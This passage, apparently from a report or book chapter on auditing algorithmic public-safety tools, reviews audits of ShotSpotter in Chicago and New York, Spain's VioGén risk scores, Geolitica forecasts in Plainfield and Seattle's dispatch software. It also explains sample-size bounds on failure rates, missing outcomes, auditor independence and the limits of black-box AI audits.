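The auditors also searched officers' written reports of street stops for mentions of ShotSpotter and found 1,366 stops that they couldn't match to any particular alert. In a sample of these, many officers had mentioned only that the area had a lot of alerts. The office concluded that the system had changed how some officers saw people in those areas, an effect that nobody could have discovered by testing the detector.

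In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking replies that an alert without physical evidence isn't necessarily false. The gunman may have picked up the shell casings, and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. This is a fair objection to reading the 9.1% as a 91% false alarm rate. The company puts its false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers, citing an analysis it commissioned from Edgeworth Analytics. That analysis relied on police departments to report errors, but officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong.

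New York's figures allow a better estimate of the share of false alarms. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, reports that of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not confirm or rule out the other 771 (82%). The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all the unresolved alerts were real gunfire, to 87%, if none were. Even 5% is ten times the company's figure, though it comes from one city in one month.

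The city's contract measured something else. It required ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, even a false alarm, but counts only the failures that police confirmed. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 30 confirmed shootings, which gave a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90%. In the months that the auditors sampled, at most 20% of alerts citywide were confirmed shootings. At that rate, 21 of the 105 Manhattan alerts would have been confirmed shootings, and the system would have caught 21 of 51, or 41%.

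The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they did not confirm. They also checked the claim that ShotSpotter gets police to the scene faster. Published figures suggested a gain of about five minutes, but they were based on comparing ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about many kinds of serious crime. Police arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so about one alert in 28 led police to a confirmed shooting that no caller had reported.

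The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure because evidence can turn up later. The department didn't track such evidence, so the auditors couldn't check how often it turned up. It also said people may hesitate for minutes before calling 911, which would make the actual time savings larger. Smart Cities Dive reported that SoundThinking also said the auditors had used the wrong metrics.

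Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, under a mayor who had campaigned against it. New York's auditors recommended against renewing the city's contract without a fuller evaluation. The police department said there was no time for one, although almost six months remained. The city renewed the contract for three years that December. The New York City Comptroller's office later wrote that ShotSpotter "only identified actual shootings 13% of the time". This misstates the office's own result, since 13% is the share of alerts that police confirmed, not the share of shootings that the system detected.

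### Risk scores in Spain and crime predictions in New Jersey

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered Spain's Interior Ministry a confidential audit of VioGén, the police risk score for domestic violence, but the ministry did not give it access. Eticas then worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a group for survivors of domestic violence, on *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). They interviewed 31 women who had been through the assessment, spoke to lawyers and analysed public statistics.

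About 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the police questionnaire that produces the score. Interviews are a good way to learn that a frightened woman may not understand a question, which nobody could see in the scoring formula. Eticas estimated that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it, but it couldn't establish how many of the others needed protection. It also couldn't recalculate the scores.

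The 2024 New York Times investigation of VioGén found that, of 98 women whose killings a judicial review had examined, 55 had received a negligible or low score. This doesn't show that the scores are useless. If nine in ten of all the women assessed scored negligible or low, a woman with a higher score would be about seven times as likely to be killed as one in that group, but most of the deaths would still occur in the low-scoring group because it is much larger. To judge the scores, an auditor needs to know how many women were at each level and what protection each group received, since a high score can look wrong when protection prevents a killing.

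The ministry told the newspaper that killings are too rare to predict accurately and that VioGén had helped to reduce violence. In January 2025 it introduced a new version, VioGén 2, without the lowest risk category, under which some women had been labelled as having no appreciable risk.

Protection also makes crime forecasts hard to check, because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation, avoided this problem by examining only predictions for places that police had not patrolled. The company Geolitica had made 23,631 such predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

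The rate may have been better than chance. Geolitica's predictions covered squares 500 feet wide, and Plainfield has room for roughly 670 of them. If one robbery occurred somewhere in the city during every shift, a randomly chosen square would contain it about 0.15% of the time. Even so, the software may have been of no practical use, since officers would have had to visit more than 230 squares for each reported crime. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the predictions, if at all, and had dropped the product. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking took over parts of its business.

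### A routine audit in Seattle

The ShotSpotter, VioGén and Plainfield audits all followed public controversy. Seattle's City Auditor does its yearly surveillance reviews whether or not anyone has complained. The findings of the 2022 review of the fire department's dispatch software are fairly typical of what such an audit can find.

Garcia and Jones interviewed officials, visited the dispatch centre, and read contracts, complaints and invoices. They found that the department had kept all its dispatch data since 2003, contrary to state and city rules on deleting records. The department also shared data with outside organisations, including its ambulance contractor AMR, without agreements on how they should handle it. The approved impact report gave the annual maintenance cost as $151,380, while the latest invoice was for $201,676. The department fully accepted 17 of the auditors' 19 recommendations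 and partly accepted the other two.

These findings are useful and probably would not have come to light without an audit. But the auditors list no test of whether the software recommended the right crews. The ordinance directs them to review use, data sharing, privacy, civil liberties, complaints and cost, and does not mention accuracy.

The review also contains little evidence on fairness. The auditors concluded from the materials they reviewed that the software had not affected civil liberties. The city council had asked for a fairness analysis, and the department had proposed comparing response times across neighbourhoods but had not yet done so. Without those figures, the auditors could hardly have found unequal treatment.

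### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor reviews 300 randomly chosen calls that software sent to a nurse line and finds that none of the callers needed an ambulance. The software's failure rate could still be above zero.

If each call has a probability *p* of being a failure, the chance that *n* calls contain no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

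(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean calls. If the auditor finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out the same rate takes about 4,700 calls.

Even if Long Beach met its target of reviewing 12,000 emergency calls a year, chose the calls at random and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 4,000. That would still allow for up to 150 failures a year among 600,000 calls.

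Missed cases are particularly hard to find by sampling. On the 2014 recordings, Copenhagen's software gave no alert for about 105,000 calls, of which 146, or about one in 720, were cardiac arrests. An auditor who listened to 500 of those calls chosen at random would have had an even chance of hearing no missed arrests.

The calculation also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, they need 6,000 clean calls instead of 3,000. A bound for all callers may not hold for a minority of them. If 5% of callers speak little English, 3,000 random calls will include about 150 of theirs. Even if all of those are clean, the failure rate for this group could be 2%.

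An auditor can find failures faster by choosing suspicious calls, such as those where the caller rang again within a day or the score fell just short of an alert. This is a good way to learn what goes wrong, but it doesn't give the overall failure rate, so an agency that wants to know both also needs a random sample.

### Callers whose outcomes nobody records

A call can also seem correctly handled because nobody knows the outcome. Pamela Hogan told Seattle's 911 dispatcher that her knee hurt. A reviewer who heard only that call might have approved the transfer to the nurse line.

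Suppose auditors want to check 3,000 transferred callers. They trace 2,400 and find no failures, but the nurse line has no record of what happened to the other 600. The traced calls put an upper bound of 1 in 800 on the failure rate for callers like them. If 12 of the 600 came to serious harm, the rate for the whole sample would be 1 in 250. The missing callers may well have done worse than the rest, because anyone who died at home could not have called back. Tracing another 2,400 callers in the same way would not solve this problem.

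Denmark's national cardiac arrest register let researchers count the cardiac arrests that Copenhagen's software missed. Ambulance crews report every case in which they or a bystander attempted resuscitation, whether or not the dispatcher had suspected an arrest. A city with a nurse line could get similar information by matching transferred calls to later ambulance calls, hospital admissions and deaths. It could also phone a random sample of the callers a day later. New Orleans could phone a sample of the people who told the automated agent that they were calling about the known crash and then hung up.

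### Money, access and consequences

An auditor who depends on the audited company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. A state could pay for audits of dispatch software from a similar fund, raised by a levy on vendors.

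A paid audit can still be useful. In 2019 ShotSpotter asked the Policing Project at New York University to examine whether its microphones threatened privacy. The company says it adopted the recommendations, which included storing less audio and not sharing the sensors' exact locations. But withholding the locations made a later audit harder. New York's comptroller wanted to check whether the sensors were in the areas with the most shootings, and the police could not say exactly where the sensors were.

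*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. They can't try every input, so they may miss rare failures. They also can't easily find the cause of a failure or tell whether a repair has removed the failure or only hidden it. With access to the model's internal workings, auditors could search for failures more efficiently. They could also use documents, training data and the developer's own test results to decide where to look.

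Companies object that this access could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, or through software that lets them run tests without copying the model, and face legal penalties for leaks. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under similar protections.

With access to the models, auditors could have answered only some questions about the systems in this section. They might have learned why Copenhagen's software failed with some foreign speech, or whether VioGén's scoring formula gives too little weight to certain kinds of abuse. They couldn't have determined whether anyone fired a gun on the 771 occasions when New York police couldn't tell. The city could instead test the detector and its human reviewers by firing blank rounds and setting off fireworks at known places and times, then counting the alerts. This wouldn't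 require access to the software.

Sound audit findings may also lead to no change. Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract eight months before the inspector general's report came out. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the lead author of the internal audit procedure, and colleagues, addresses this problem. It proposes a national incident reporting system, a board to accredit and oversee auditors, and requirements for what happens after an audit. New York's comptroller follows up on its recommendations and publishes their status, but can't make the police accept them.

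A contract can give an audit more force. Under New York's agreement, if ShotSpotter misses its target in a borough in two months of a quarter, the city already gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The city could apply the same penalty to false alarms. It could also make renewal depend on a published evaluation, due early enough that the police could not say there was no time.
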